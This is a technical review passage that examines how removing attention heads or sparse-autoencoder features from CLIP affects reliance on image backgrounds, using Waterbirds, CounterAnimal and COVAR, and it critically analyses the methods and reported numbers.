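A head is a large unit to remove, because its output can carry several kinds of information. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, worked with smaller units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a large dictionary of directions, called features, while using only a few at a time. For an internal vector x, the reconstruction is

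x̂ = Σ_j f_j(x) n_j + b

where n_j is the direction of feature j, f_j(x) is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant vector. Most of the f_j(x) are zero. The dictionaries had 49,152 features for vectors of 768 numbers, so a feature could in principle stand for something as specific as a pond or a bamboo grove.

Joseph and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32, separately for each layer. They then

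1. measured how active each feature was, on average, on training pictures with each kind of background
2. selected the features whose average activity differed between the backgrounds by more than a threshold
3. set those features to zero in one layer and let the rest of the model run
4. chose the threshold on validation pictures and measured accuracy on the test set.

They chose the threshold in two ways. Under the strict rule, they maximized overall and worst-group accuracy together. The best worst-group accuracy under this rule was 24.6%, up from 22.4%, after removing features in layer 2. The relaxed rule allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4% to improve the worst group's. Its best worst-group accuracy was 36.6%, in layer 5, while overall accuracy rose from 68.8% to 70.1%.

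Joseph and colleagues also removed random features, which left worst-group accuracy within half a point of the original in every layer, so the choice of features mattered. But the 36.6% result comes from the best of 36 combinations of layer and autoencoder under the relaxed rule. Worst-group accuracy rose in 16 of them, stayed the same in 14 and fell in 6. Picking the best combination by its test result makes the method look more reliable than it is.

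The autoencoder method's best gain is 14 points, about the same as for ViT-B/16 in the head experiments, but the two methods are hard to compare. ViT-B/32 started much lower and still misclassified nearly two thirds of its worst group afterwards. Unlike TextSpan, the autoencoder method needs training pictures with background labels. It also removes a feature from the residual stream, which changes the input to every later layer, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues changed only what the heads add directly to the image vector.

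The best layers also differ from those containing the location heads that Gandelsman and colleagues removed, which are all late in the model. Removing features from the last two layers had almost no benefit. Joseph and colleagues suggest that widespread features such as backgrounds are easier to separate in early layers, before the model mixes them with other information. In their test with portraits, where blond hair was the misleading cue for gender, the best results came from later layers. The two tests differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence for their explanation.

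Removing background information does not require changing anything inside the model. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) describes image vectors as weighted combinations of a few concepts. Setting the weights of land concepts such as "bamboo" to zero raised accuracy for images of waterbirds on land from 48% to 60%. A gain on Waterbirds is therefore not evidence that background information is confined to particular heads.

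*From Weights to Concepts* describes a way to remove only part of a head. It splits the matrices of the 64 late heads in ViT-L/14 into 4,096 directions and describes each direction with five concepts. GPT-5-mini rates from 1 to 5 how closely each description relates to backgrounds or locations, and the method removes every direction rated 3 or higher. This could preserve a location head's other contributions, and it replaces a person's judgement with a rule that others can repeat.

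### What the pasted backgrounds reveal about the heads

In ordinary photographs, a head that responds to posture can look like a location head. In Waterbirds, the scene behind a bird does not depend on its posture. Removing the location heads narrows the gap between backgrounds, which is therefore evidence that these heads respond to the scene rather than to posture.

Yeo and colleagues found further support when they gave CLIP the names of the backgrounds instead of the birds. In ViT-L/14, head 2 of layer 22 contributed most to the right answer. Gandelsman and colleagues had already labelled this head "locations", based on texts that describe its output on ImageNet, whereas Yeo and colleagues identified it by its contribution to a classification task.

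The label "location" may still be too specific. Water scenes tend to be bluer and smoother than land scenes, so a head that responded to large blue areas would also help CLIP recognise the background, and removing it would narrow the gap in the same way. Removing the colour heads, or pasting the birds onto greyscale scenes, would test this possibility better than removing random heads.

### Two classes and two hundred species

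Waterbirds accuracy cannot show whether CLIP still recognises species after removing background cues, because the only labels are waterbird and landbird. All terns are waterbirds, so a model can confuse tern species with one another without lowering its score. A model that always recognised the broad class but guessed at random among the species within it would score 100% on Waterbirds. If it had to name the original 200 species, with equally many pictures of each, it would score 1% on average, however the species were divided between the two classes.

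The two tasks also depend on different information. Webbed feet, a long bill or a duck's general shape may be enough to recognise a waterbird, while telling two terns apart may depend on the colour of the bill tip. If a location head carries some of that finer detail, removing the whole head deletes the detail without affecting the Waterbirds score.

Even for the two broad classes, the benefit depends on how often the background doesn't match the bird. In the test set, half of the pictures have a mismatch, far more than would be usual in the wild. If 95% of the backgrounds matched, as in the standard training set, and both classes were equally common, the group accuracies above would give the following overall accuracies, in percent.

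| Model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3 | 86.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 92.1 | 92.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | 81.7 | 79.4 |
| ViT-B/16, Balasubramanian and colleagues | 91.3 | 83.1 |

Only ViT-L/14 would improve, and by half a point. In the other three cases, CLIP would lose more on the many birds in their usual surroundings than it would gain on the few that are out of place. The loss could be larger on ordinary CUB photographs, because habitat can also help to distinguish species within the same broad class.

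## Whether the same removal works with many animal classes

Yeo and colleagues also removed the location heads before testing CLIP on CounterAnimal, a set of ordinary photographs of 45 kinds of animal. CLIP chooses among 1,000 answers on this dataset, compared with two on Waterbirds. Removing the heads had helped on Waterbirds, but it lowered accuracy on CounterAnimal in all three models.

### Easy and hard photographs

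Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal to measure how much CLIP depends on backgrounds that occur in nature. They did not paste animals onto new scenes. Instead, they

1. collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, using animal names that are also ImageNet classes
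2. discarded photographs with wrong labels, damage or more than one kind of animal, and those in which the animal was hard to see
3. labelled the background of each remaining photograph by hand with one of 14 words, such as "water", "snow" or "grass"
4. classified the photographs with a CLIP ViT-B/32 and kept the animals whose accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds.

For each of these animals, the easy set contains photographs with the background on which CLIP did best, and the hard set contains those with the background on which it did worst. The easy set has 7,174 photographs and the hard set has 5,926. The table gives the ViT-B/32's accuracy, in percent, on four of the animals.

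| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.6 | grass | 70.9 |
| Vulture | sky | 87.8 | tree | 41.8 |
| Flamingo | water | 79.7 | sky | 55.5 |
| Dung beetle | earth | 56.9 | a person's hand | 17.0 |

The easy background is usually the more common one. For 44 of the animals, Wang and colleagues looked at the 100 most relevant pictures in LAION-5B, a public collection of image-text pairs from the web. The easy background was more common for 36 of them. Prairie chickens, for example, appeared on grass 61 times and on snow once. One exception is the ptarmigan, a grouse of cold regions, whose easy background is snow but which appeared on snow 13 times and on grass 15 times.

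The accuracy gap between the easy and hard photographs is largest for one model, at 30.2 points, because that model's accuracy decided which photographs count as hard. The gap is 20.0 points for the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B, 16.0 for the ViT-L/14 and 12.6 for the ViT-H/14. Averaging over 80 differently worded sentences per class reduced the gap from 30.2 to 23.5 points for the model used to select the photographs. For a few animals, including hyenas and beavers, some other CLIP models did better on the hard photographs than on the easy ones.

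*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that the two sets also show different individual animals, so a lower score on the hard set may not be due to the background.

### What happened without the location heads

Yeo and colleagues used OpenCLIP models of the same three sizes as on Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy on the hard set, in percent.

| Model | Unchanged | Location heads removed | Change |
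|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 54.8 | 52.6 | −2.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 66.1 | 62.5 | −3.6 |
| ViT-H/14 | 72.7 | 71.4 | −1.3 |

If these heads caused errors mainly when an animal was in an unusual place, removing them should have helped on these photographs. The model that loses the most here, ViT-L/14, had the largest gain on Waterbirds.

The paper also reports that the gap in accuracy between the easy and hard sets widened after the removal, from 21.1 to 23.3 points in ViT-B/16, for example. The gap adds no information to the table above, because the gap and the accuracy on the hard set add up to the same total before and after the removal (75.9 in ViT-B/16, and 81.9 and 87.4 in the other two models). The paper therefore seems to have calculated both gaps from the unchanged model's accuracy on the easy set. Nobody has published the accuracy on the easy photographs after the removal.

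The interpretation depends on that missing figure. If the removal lowered accuracy by five points on the easy set and two on the hard set, CLIP would depend less on backgrounds, as intended, but be worse on both sets. If accuracy on the easy set barely changed, the removed heads would have been helping mostly with animals in unusual places, which would be odd for heads that encode location.

The experiment also has no control that removes random heads. Removing any group of late heads might lower accuracy by a few points when there are 1,000 possible answers, so the loss does not prove that location information specifically was useful. Still, the loss shows that a gain on Waterbirds does not reliably predict the effect of the same procedure on a task with many classes.

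### How one head can mislead and help on the same photograph

A head affects CLIP's choice between two classes through the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the score of its rival. If c is the head's output, and t₁ and t₂ are the text vectors of the right class and the rival, the head adds

c · (t₁ − t₂)

to the margin. The same output can therefore raise one margin and lower another, depending on which two classes CLIP compares.

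In an invented example, a photograph shows a seaside sparrow in a salt marsh. A location head's output minus its average has length 2 and points in a direction that represents wet surroundings. The text vectors' components along this direction are 0.9 for "waterbird", −0.1 for "landbird", 0.6 for "seaside sparrow" and −0.2 for "vesper sparrow". Multiplying these by 2 gives the head's contributions to the four scores, which are 1.8, −0.2, 1.2 and −0.4.

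A sparrow is a landbird, so the head adds −0.2 − 1.8 = −2.0 to the margin in the two-class task. In the choice between the two sparrows, it adds 1.2 − (−0.4) = +1.6. The contributions of the other heads are also invented. CLIP is right when the total is positive.

| Right answer and rival | Other heads | Location head | Total | Total after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, not waterbird | +1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
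| Seaside sparrow, not vesper sparrow | −0.4 | +1.6 | +1.2 | −0.4 |

Ablating the head corrects the first answer and spoils the second, although the photograph and the head's output are the same in both rows.

Removing the head doesn't always help, even when the background is misleading. If the seaside sparrow sat in a dry field and the head's output were −2 instead of 2, the head would add −1.6 to the margin between the sparrows. The total margin would be −2.0 with the head and −0.4 without it. CLIP would name the wrong sparrow either way, because the other heads do not provide enough evidence about the bird itself.

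CounterAnimal includes real pairs of this kind. The ptarmigan's easy background is snow and its hard background is grass, while the reverse is true for the prairie chicken. A head that distinguishes snow from grass should help CLIP tell these birds apart in the easy set and mislead it in the hard set. Two songbirds, the brambling and the bulbul, also have opposite backgrounds, with grass easy for the brambling and sky easy for the bulbul.

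*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* turns both pairs into two-class tests. When choosing between brambling and bulbul, SigLIP 2 scored only 36.3% in its worst group. This rose to 56.7% after extra training made the image encoder give a bird nearly the same vector on any background. Ignoring the background can help with real photographs of fairly similar birds, at least when there are only two answers and the background favours the wrong one. But the training changed the whole encoder and used thousands of cut-out birds from CUB, which is a much larger intervention than removing a few heads.

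When a model chooses among 1,000 classes, a background that is unusual for an animal can still help identify it. Sky is an unusual background for a flamingo and may favour other birds, but it also makes snakes, fish and refrigerators less likely. Removing the location heads removes both effects. Waterbirds has only two classes, so a mismatched background always favours the wrong one.

This could explain the losses on CounterAnimal, but nobody has tested it by checking which wrong answers CLIP gave after the removal. The right answer is often close behind CLIP's first choice. In Wang and colleagues' results, the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B ranks the right animal first in 66.3% of the hard photographs and in the top five in 89.8%. Small changes in the gaps between a few classes' scores can therefore turn many wrong answers right or right answers wrong.

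### How Locate-Then-Correct chooses heads

Locate-Then-Correct, Yeo and colleagues' own method, selects heads by their effect on CLIP's mistakes instead of by their texts. It needs pictures labeled with both class and background. Among the pictures whose background contradicts the class, such as landbirds on water, it separates those that CLIP gets wrong from those it gets right.

For each picture, the method calculates how much each head adds to the margin between two classes. When there are more than two classes, it measures the margin against the second most probable class. The head that adds the most gets one point, and the others get none. Averaging these points over a group of pictures gives each head's share.

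The method then subtracts each head's share among the correctly classified pictures from its share among the misclassified ones. Here is an invented example with 100 pictures of each kind, in which only three heads ever come first.

| Head | Points on 100 misclassified pictures | Points on 100 correct pictures | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | +0.40 |
| B | 15 | 65 | −0.50 |
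| C | 25 | 15 | +0.10 |

To ignore small differences, the method sets a threshold of one divided by the number of heads that ever come first, which is 0.33 here. Head A's difference exceeds the threshold, so head A counts as spurious. Subtracting in the opposite order gives +0.50 for head B, so it counts as a class head. The method leaves head C unchanged.

The reasoning is that the background favours the wrong answer in these groups, so the dominant head probably carries information about the background when CLIP is wrong and about the bird when CLIP is right. This works only if the point for a misclassified picture goes to the head that contributed most to the *wrong* answer. The paper's notation is inconsistent here, defining the margin by the predicted class in one passage and by the correct class in another.

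Using only the mismatched groups was essential in the smallest model, ViT-B/16. When Yeo and colleagues searched all Waterbirds pictures, the method failed to distinguish class heads from spurious ones, and worst-group accuracy was 15%, compared with 73.3% when they searched only the mismatched groups. In ViT-L/14, the search found the same heads either way.

After the search, the method makes two changes. It mean-ablates the spurious heads. It also strengthens the class heads, using visual differences between the two classes that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, lists in short phrases. Each difference consists of one phrase per class. If t₁ and t₂ are now the vectors of these two phrases, the direction that separates them is

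u = (t₁ − t₂) / ‖t₁ − t₂‖

and the new output of a class head with output z is

z′ = z + (z · u) u

This doubles the part of the output that lies along u. If z is (0.3, 1) and u is (1, 0), z′ is (0.6, 1). The step adds no evidence about the picture, so if the output points towards the wrong class, as (−0.3, 1) does, the step doubles that error too.

The phrases can also reintroduce the background cue. One of the paper's example pairs for waterbirds and landbirds is "water background" and "land background". Strengthening this direction would give the background more influence wherever a class head carries some information about it.

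### Small gains on the hard set

For CounterAnimal, Yeo and colleagues reused the spurious heads they had found on Waterbirds instead of searching again. The test therefore also shows whether heads chosen on images of birds pasted onto backgrounds are still good choices for ordinary photographs of 45 animal classes.

The table gives the change in accuracy on the hard set, in points, for the method and three others. Roboshot edits the whole image vector, removing directions that a language model labels as misleading and strengthening useful ones. Ortho-Cali changes the text vectors so that the background affects them less.

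| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location heads removed | −2.2 | −3.6 | −1.3 |
| Roboshot | −1.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Ortho-Cali | −1.9 | −6.1 | −2.3 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

Only Locate-Then-Correct improves accuracy, raising it to 55.2%, 66.3% and 73.8%. All three alternatives had improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in at least two of the three models, so removing heads is not the only approach whose gains fail to carry over.

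However, the gains are very small. If every photograph counts equally, 0.2 points is a net gain of about 12 correctly classified photographs out of 5,926. The paper gives no range of uncertainty for these results. The abstract of *Locate then Correct*, the version for the ICML machine-learning conference, reports a gain of over 50% in worst-group accuracy, which describes results on tests such as Waterbirds much better than those on CounterAnimal.

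### Which part of the method produces the gain

Yeo and colleagues measured the effect of each change separately, on Waterbirds and in a test of gender bias. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent.

| Change | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Spurious heads ablated | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Class heads strengthened | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
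| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

Strengthening the class heads helps more than ablating the spurious heads in every model. In the two larger models, it produces nearly all of the gain, and adding ablation contributes less than two points. In ViT-L/14, ablation alone does no better than the older procedure of removing the location heads, which gave 61.8% in the same study.

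Applying both steps to random heads made every model worse, so the choice of heads clearly matters for the two steps together. The location of the strengthening also matters. Applying it to the whole image vector, with the same kind of phrases, gave between 42.8% and 45.6%, which is close to the unchanged ViT-L/14 and below the other two models.

No such breakdown exists for CounterAnimal, so it is not known whether ablating the heads from Waterbirds helped at all on the 45 animals. The small gains could have come from both steps, or the strengthening could have made up for a loss from the ablation.

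The results also vary with the phrases GPT-4o supplies. Across three sets of phrases, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 0.5 points in ViT-B/16, 2.9 in ViT-L/14 and 5.5 in ViT-H/14. Accuracy on CounterAnimal may vary less because it is averaged over many classes, but the paper does not repeat the CounterAnimal test with other phrases.

### How the class pairs were chosen

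Strengthening needs a pair of classes, and with 1,000 classes the choice of pair is not obvious. Yeo and colleagues used the labelled photographs of the easy set to find the class that CLIP most often gave by mistake for each of the 45 animals. If CLIP most often mistook polar bears for arctic foxes, for example, they asked GPT-4o for three visual differences between those animals.

To classify a hard photograph, the method first takes CLIP's ordinary answer. If that answer is in the list of confusions, the method looks up the matching pair, strengthens the class heads along the corresponding directions and classifies the photograph again, with all 1,000 answers still possible. The pair can still be the wrong one. For example, CLIP might mistake a seal for a polar bear, and the method would then use the differences between polar bears and arctic foxes, which help little in recognizing seals.

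This procedure gives Locate-Then-Correct information that plain head removal lacks. The list covers exactly the 45 animals in the test and shows which mistakes CLIP tends to make on them. Roboshot and Ortho-Cali received the same pairs and still did worse than the unchanged model, so the pairs alone do not guarantee a gain. But comparing Locate-Then-Correct with removing the location heads does not isolate the choice of heads, because Locate-Then-Correct also uses labelled photographs and a language model to improve the remaining heads.

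A better comparison would ablate only the heads that Locate-Then-Correct selects, without strengthening any. It would then ablate the same number of location heads, and the same number of random heads.

### Background heads and association heads

The two methods also remove different heads. In ViT-L/14, Locate-Then-Correct selects a single spurious head, head 14 of layer 23. Its top texts are "An image with dogs", "Majestic soaring birds", "Graceful swimming fish", "An image with bikes" and "Picture with boats". Someone looking for location heads would probably not choose it based on these texts. The method does not remove head 2 of layer 22, the "locations" head that contributes most to naming the background.

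Yeo and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of head. A background head carries information about the scene, such as the presence of water. An association head links the scene to the class, so it adds evidence for "waterbird" when the picture contains water. Either kind can lead CLIP to misclassify a landbird on a lake. Without an association head, CLIP should still recognise the lake but be less likely to infer a waterbird from it. Removing a background head should also make CLIP worse at recognising the lake itself.

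To test this, they had CLIP name the backgrounds of Waterbirds pictures and ablated each kind of head in turn. Accuracy dropped much more steeply without the background heads than without the association heads. In another test, CLIP had to name the bird class and the background together, with sentences like "A photo of a landbird on ocean". Ablating the association heads again caused only a small drop, so these heads do not seem essential for recognising either the bird or the scene.

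Captions that a language model wrote for each picture provide further evidence. Yeo and colleagues measured how much each word contributed to the match between the caption and the heads' output, using SHAP, a method for dividing a score among the inputs that produced it. In ViT-L/14, the top words were "forest", "bamboo" and "beach" for the background head, and "tern", "warbler" and "gull" for the class head. The association head's list included both bird words ("beak", "warbler", "gull") and background words ("bamboo", "lake", "forest").

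CLIP's training could plausibly produce this kind of association. Wang and colleagues prove for a simplified, linear version of CLIP that training aligns a background with an animal's name if the two occur together often enough and the background is prominent enough.

The ablation evidence is weaker than it looks. Yeo and colleagues chose the background heads because they contributed most to naming the background, so a large drop after removing them is partly a result of that choice. A small drop after removing another head could mean that other heads carry the same information about the scene. The mixed list of words fits both an association head and a head that carries some information about birds and some about backgrounds without linking them. To distinguish the two, researchers could paste the same bird onto many scenes and check whether the head's output moves towards "waterbird" when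 the scene contains water, even after they remove the direction for water itself.

The distinction did not appear in every task either. When Yeo and colleagues studied gender bias in pictures of people at work, the same heads carried gender and linked it to occupations.

If the distinction is right, the losses on CounterAnimal may occur because removing heads labelled "location" deletes scene information that CLIP can use to rule out wrong answers. Removing an association head might leave that information in place. But the ablation tests used only Waterbirds, so this remains a hypothesis for the 45 animals in CounterAnimal.

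Work on whole image vectors supports the more general point that a good detector of a cue is not necessarily a good thing to remove. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SwordBench*, compared ways of finding a direction that represents an attribute and subtracting it from the image vector. They define collateral damage as the loss of accuracy on pictures that lack the attribute:

damage = accuracy before removal − accuracy after removal

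In a test on portraits, where the task was to tell men from women, 39 other attributes were removed one at a time from DINOv2's vectors. Two of the methods detected the attributes equally well on average, ranking a picture with the attribute above one without it 83% of the time. But removing the directions found by one method caused 15.3 points of damage, compared with 0.6 for the other. Zaigrajew and colleagues include CounterAnimal in their benchmark but leave removing cues from several heads to future work.

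### From 45 animals to 200 bird species

CounterAnimal is closer to fine-grained recognition than Waterbirds is, because CLIP has to name the animal. But its 45 animals are ImageNet classes that range from scorpions to polar bears, and only 14 are birds. The set includes some close relatives, such as three kinds of grouse, two foxes and four snakes, but the published results after removing heads are averages over all classes, so they do not show whether the losses were larger for the grouse than for the polar bear.

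On CUB, every wrong answer would be another bird, so the location heads would no longer help rule out fish or furniture. They could still help distinguish species with different habitats, like the two sparrows.

Locate-Then-Correct would also be harder to set up for 200 species. Its search needs pictures in which the background contradicts the class, so someone would have to decide which backgrounds contradict each species. Reusing the heads found on Waterbirds would avoid this work, but all sparrows have the same label in that task, so the search could have selected a head for removal even if it helps distinguish sparrow species.

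A typical CUB picture also resembles those in the easy set more than those in the hard set, and the accuracy on the easy set without the location heads is unknown.

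## Whether the background causes the errors

Removing a location head can correct a wrong answer only if background information helped cause that answer. If few of CLIP's mistakes on CounterAnimal come from backgrounds, the losses after head removal are less surprising. *Concept Regions Matter*, by Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, estimates how many of these mistakes come from backgrounds by measuring how much each region of a picture contributes to CLIP's answer.

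### Masking one region at a time

The method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), works on one picture and one class text at a time. It

1. groups the patches into seven clusters with similar vectors, which often correspond to things such as an animal, water or sky
2. masks one cluster by setting the attention weights on its patches to zero and rescaling the other weights to add up to one
3. measures how far the similarity between the picture and the text falls
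4. repeats this for every cluster and turns the drops into weights.

If s is the original similarity and s_k the similarity with cluster k masked, the weight of cluster k is

w_k = (s − s_k) / Σ_j (s − s_j)

In an invented example with only three clusters, CLIP misclassifies a picture of a landbird beside a lake as a duck, and the picture's similarity to the duck text is 0.30.

| Masked cluster | Similarity after masking | Drop | Weight |
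|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Water | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Reeds | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Assigning each patch its cluster's weight produces a heatmap. Here the heatmap would be brightest on the water, which would mean that most of the evidence for "duck" came from the water.

It is unclear how much of the model the mask affects. According to the main paper, CCI masks the cluster in every layer and head, but according to the supplement, only in the final layer. Masking only the final layer would leave intact any information from the region that had already reached the class token in earlier layers. Gandelsman and colleagues found that the last four attention layers all matter, so masking one of them could miss much of the region's influence.

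To test the heatmaps, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels of ImageNet pictures with noise, a few at a time, and tracked CLIP's accuracy. They scored each method by the area under the accuracy curve, which is smaller when accuracy falls faster, so lower scores are better. CCI scored 0.181, compared with 0.246 for the best older method. However, *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) warns that deletion tests like this one are only proxies, and that other checks have exposed problems in methods that did well on them.

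### How the errors are sorted

For every misclassified picture, Agarwal and colleagues computed the heatmap for the class that CLIP wrongly chose. They used GroundedSAM, a system that outlines objects named in a text prompt, to divide the picture into foreground and background. They measured how well the heatmap matched each part using intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. They counted an error as background-driven if the heatmap matched the background better than the foreground.

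GPT-4o classified the remaining errors by whether the right class and the predicted class look alike. A siamang (a kind of gibbon) mistaken for a chimpanzee counts as a fine-grained confusion, while a lion mistaken for a bicycle does not. GPT-4o received only the two class names, not the picture, so if CLIP confuses two similar animals because the animal in the picture is half hidden, the mistake still counts as a fine-grained confusion.

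Agarwal and colleagues compared GroundedSAM's outlines with existing annotations for 12,419 ImageNet pictures. The average intersection over union was 0.93, so the outlines are accurate. This comparison does not test the heatmaps or GPT-4o's judgements.

### The errors on CounterAnimal

The table shows the results for a ViT-B/16. The last row multiplies the two above it.

| | Easy set | Hard set |
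|---|---|---|
| Misclassified, % of photographs | 32.1 | 46.6 |
| Background-driven, % of errors | 6.23 | 7.26 |
| Background-driven, % of photographs | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The background percentages appear to be shares of CLIP's errors, although the paper does not state this explicitly. They belong to the same breakdown as the fine-grained confusions, which make up 60.4% across both sets. That figure must be a share of the errors, because CLIP misclassifies fewer than half of the photographs in either set.

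If the sorting is right, removing every misleading background without side effects would therefore gain at most 2.0 points on the easy set and 3.4 on the hard set. Even if the background percentages were shares of all photographs, the limits would be only 6.2 and 7.3 points. Removing the location heads from Yeo and colleagues' ViT-B/16 lowered its score on the hard set by 2.2 points. That model had different training data, but side effects can easily outweigh such a small possible gain.

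The error rates on the two sets differ by 14.5 points, but background-driven errors account for only 1.4 of them. *Concept Regions Matter* points to other differences between the photographs, such as the poses of the flamingos.

About a third of the errors are neither caused by the background nor fine-grained. Some come from other objects in the picture, such as a bucket in one of the paper's ImageNet examples. Others may come from the class names. *From What to How* (2025) looked for internal components of CLIP that contributed more strongly than expected to confident predictions of an ImageNet class, and found more than 220 cases of failure. These involved ambiguous names ("crane" can mean a bird or a machine), compound names such as "Egyptian cat", text written in the picture, and misleading visual cues. CLIP was less affected by the visual cues than ordinary linear classifiers were, but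 was worse at handling ambiguous names and text.

### Background effects that the sorting misses

The limits of 2.0 and 3.4 points could be too low, because CCI explains the score of the class that CLIP predicted, while an error depends on the difference between that score and the correct class's score. Suppose CLIP classifies a seaside sparrow as a vesper sparrow, and the image's similarities with the two texts break down as follows.

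| Source | Seaside sparrow (right) | Vesper sparrow (chosen) |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.203 | 0.200 |
| Background | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| Total | 0.208 | 0.210 |

The bird supplies 95% of the score for the wrong answer, so the heatmap would be brightest on the bird, and GPT-4o would presumably label the two sparrows as similar. The error would then count as a fine-grained confusion, even though CLIP would have classified the sparrow correctly without the background. The closer two classes are, the less background evidence it takes to change the prediction, so this way of sorting errors is least reliable on the confusions that matter most in fine-grained recognition.

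The sorting also misses errors caused by the absence of a helpful background. Suppose a bird is usually photographed by a stream, and CLIP recognises it partly from the stream. If the bird appears in a living room, CLIP may mistake it for a similar bird based on its body alone. The heatmap would again fall on the bird, even though the missing stream caused the error.

A more direct test is to remove the background and classify the picture again. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues did this on CounterAnimal with a CLIP ViT-L/14 in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025). They automatically cut out the animal, put it on plain grey and cropped the picture around it. The accuracy gap between the easy and hard sets fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. If the gap came entirely from backgrounds, it should have disappeared.

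Another test used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that accepts an outline showing where to look but still receives the whole picture. Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 84.4% on the easy set and from 62.0% to 69.2% on the hard set. These gains are more than twice the limits calculated from the heatmaps, but the gap between the two sets fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points.

But the background probably doesn't account for all of the gains. The segmentation produced several outlines per picture, and Rubinstein and colleagues used the true label to pick the one that gave the right class the highest probability, so the model had several attempts at each picture. In the grey-background test, cropping also made the animal larger, which can help regardless of the background. The models also differed from the one in the heatmap analysis.

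When they chose the outline without the label, the gap in the grey-background test was still only 8.8 points, so the choice of outline hardly affects that result. For some other CLIP models, including a ViT-L/14 trained on the filtered DataComp dataset, the gap remained almost unchanged at about 10 points. Both approaches therefore indicate that most of the gap has causes other than the background, but the background's estimated share is about a tenth with the heatmaps and up to about two fifths with the cut-outs.

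### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR (short for "controlled variants") to change one factor at a time, which is not possible with CounterAnimal's photographs. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used the image editor Emu2 to place each object in 20 settings, such as a desert, a railway track and a living room. This produced 33,000 pictures.

They then made 11 more versions of each of the 33,000 starting pictures: four with a smaller object, two from new viewpoints, and one each with a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a rotation, a shift and a crop. This gave 396,000 pictures, including the originals. They tested 18 models from the CLIP and SigLIP families.

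On the new backgrounds, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was right 52.2% of the time, an average of 23.8 points less than on the original pictures. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels (birds that live along streams).

The sorting can miss many errors caused by changing the background. Only 15.6% of the model's errors on the new backgrounds were counted as background-driven, and these were on 7.5% of the pictures. But changing the backgrounds had added errors on about 24% of the pictures, or about 16% if the reported drop is relative to the original accuracy. Most of the added errors were therefore put in other categories, even though the editor was only supposed to change the background.

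Damage to the objects could explain some of this. In a study with 41 participants, the edited pictures scored 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, so obvious damage was rare. People may still overlook small changes that affect CLIP. Losing helpful backgrounds is at least as plausible an explanation, since the new setting was usually wrong for the object.

CLIP's most common answers on each background provide evidence that does not depend on heatmaps. All 33 classes appear equally often on every background, so the most common answers should be much the same on each if the background had no influence. They were locomotive, bullet train and freight car on railway tracks, but water ouzel and hermit crab on rocky shores. Some of the train answers may be partly right if the editor added a train to the tracks, which the ratings of the original object would not show.

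### What happens when the object is small

The next table shows accuracy on the new backgrounds and on the versions with smaller objects, followed by the share of errors in each category. All figures are percentages.

| Model and training data | New background: accuracy | Background-driven | Fine-grained | Small object: accuracy | Background-driven | Fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9 | 14.0 | 37.3 | 22.1 | 38.2 | 21.4 |
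| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 15.6 | 43.7 | 25.0 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8 | 23.6 | 40.9 | 24.2 | 50.7 | 16.1 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7 | 14.2 | 49.3 | 27.2 | 30.5 | 28.4 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 49.8 | 30.1 | 35.5 | 27.8 |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 60.2 | 16.4 | 54.8 | 31.0 | 33.8 | 30.9 |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B, 378 pixels | 65.2 | 15.9 | 54.4 | 39.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 |

On the new backgrounds, fine-grained confusions outnumber background-driven errors in 17 of the 18 models. For small objects, *Concept Regions Matter* reports more background-driven errors than fine-grained confusions in 14 of the 18 models, which contradicts its claim that fine-grained confusions are the main source of error in every part of COVAR.

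For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, the fine-grained share of errors nearly halves with small objects, mostly because total errors rise. As a share of all pictures, fine-grained errors fall only from 20.9% to 17.8%. Background-driven errors rise from 7.5% to 25.4% of all pictures, which accounts for about two thirds of the loss in accuracy.

Changing the viewpoint lowered the same model's accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but the share of its errors driven by the background rose only from 15.6% to 16.8%. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply with little change in the share of background-driven errors.

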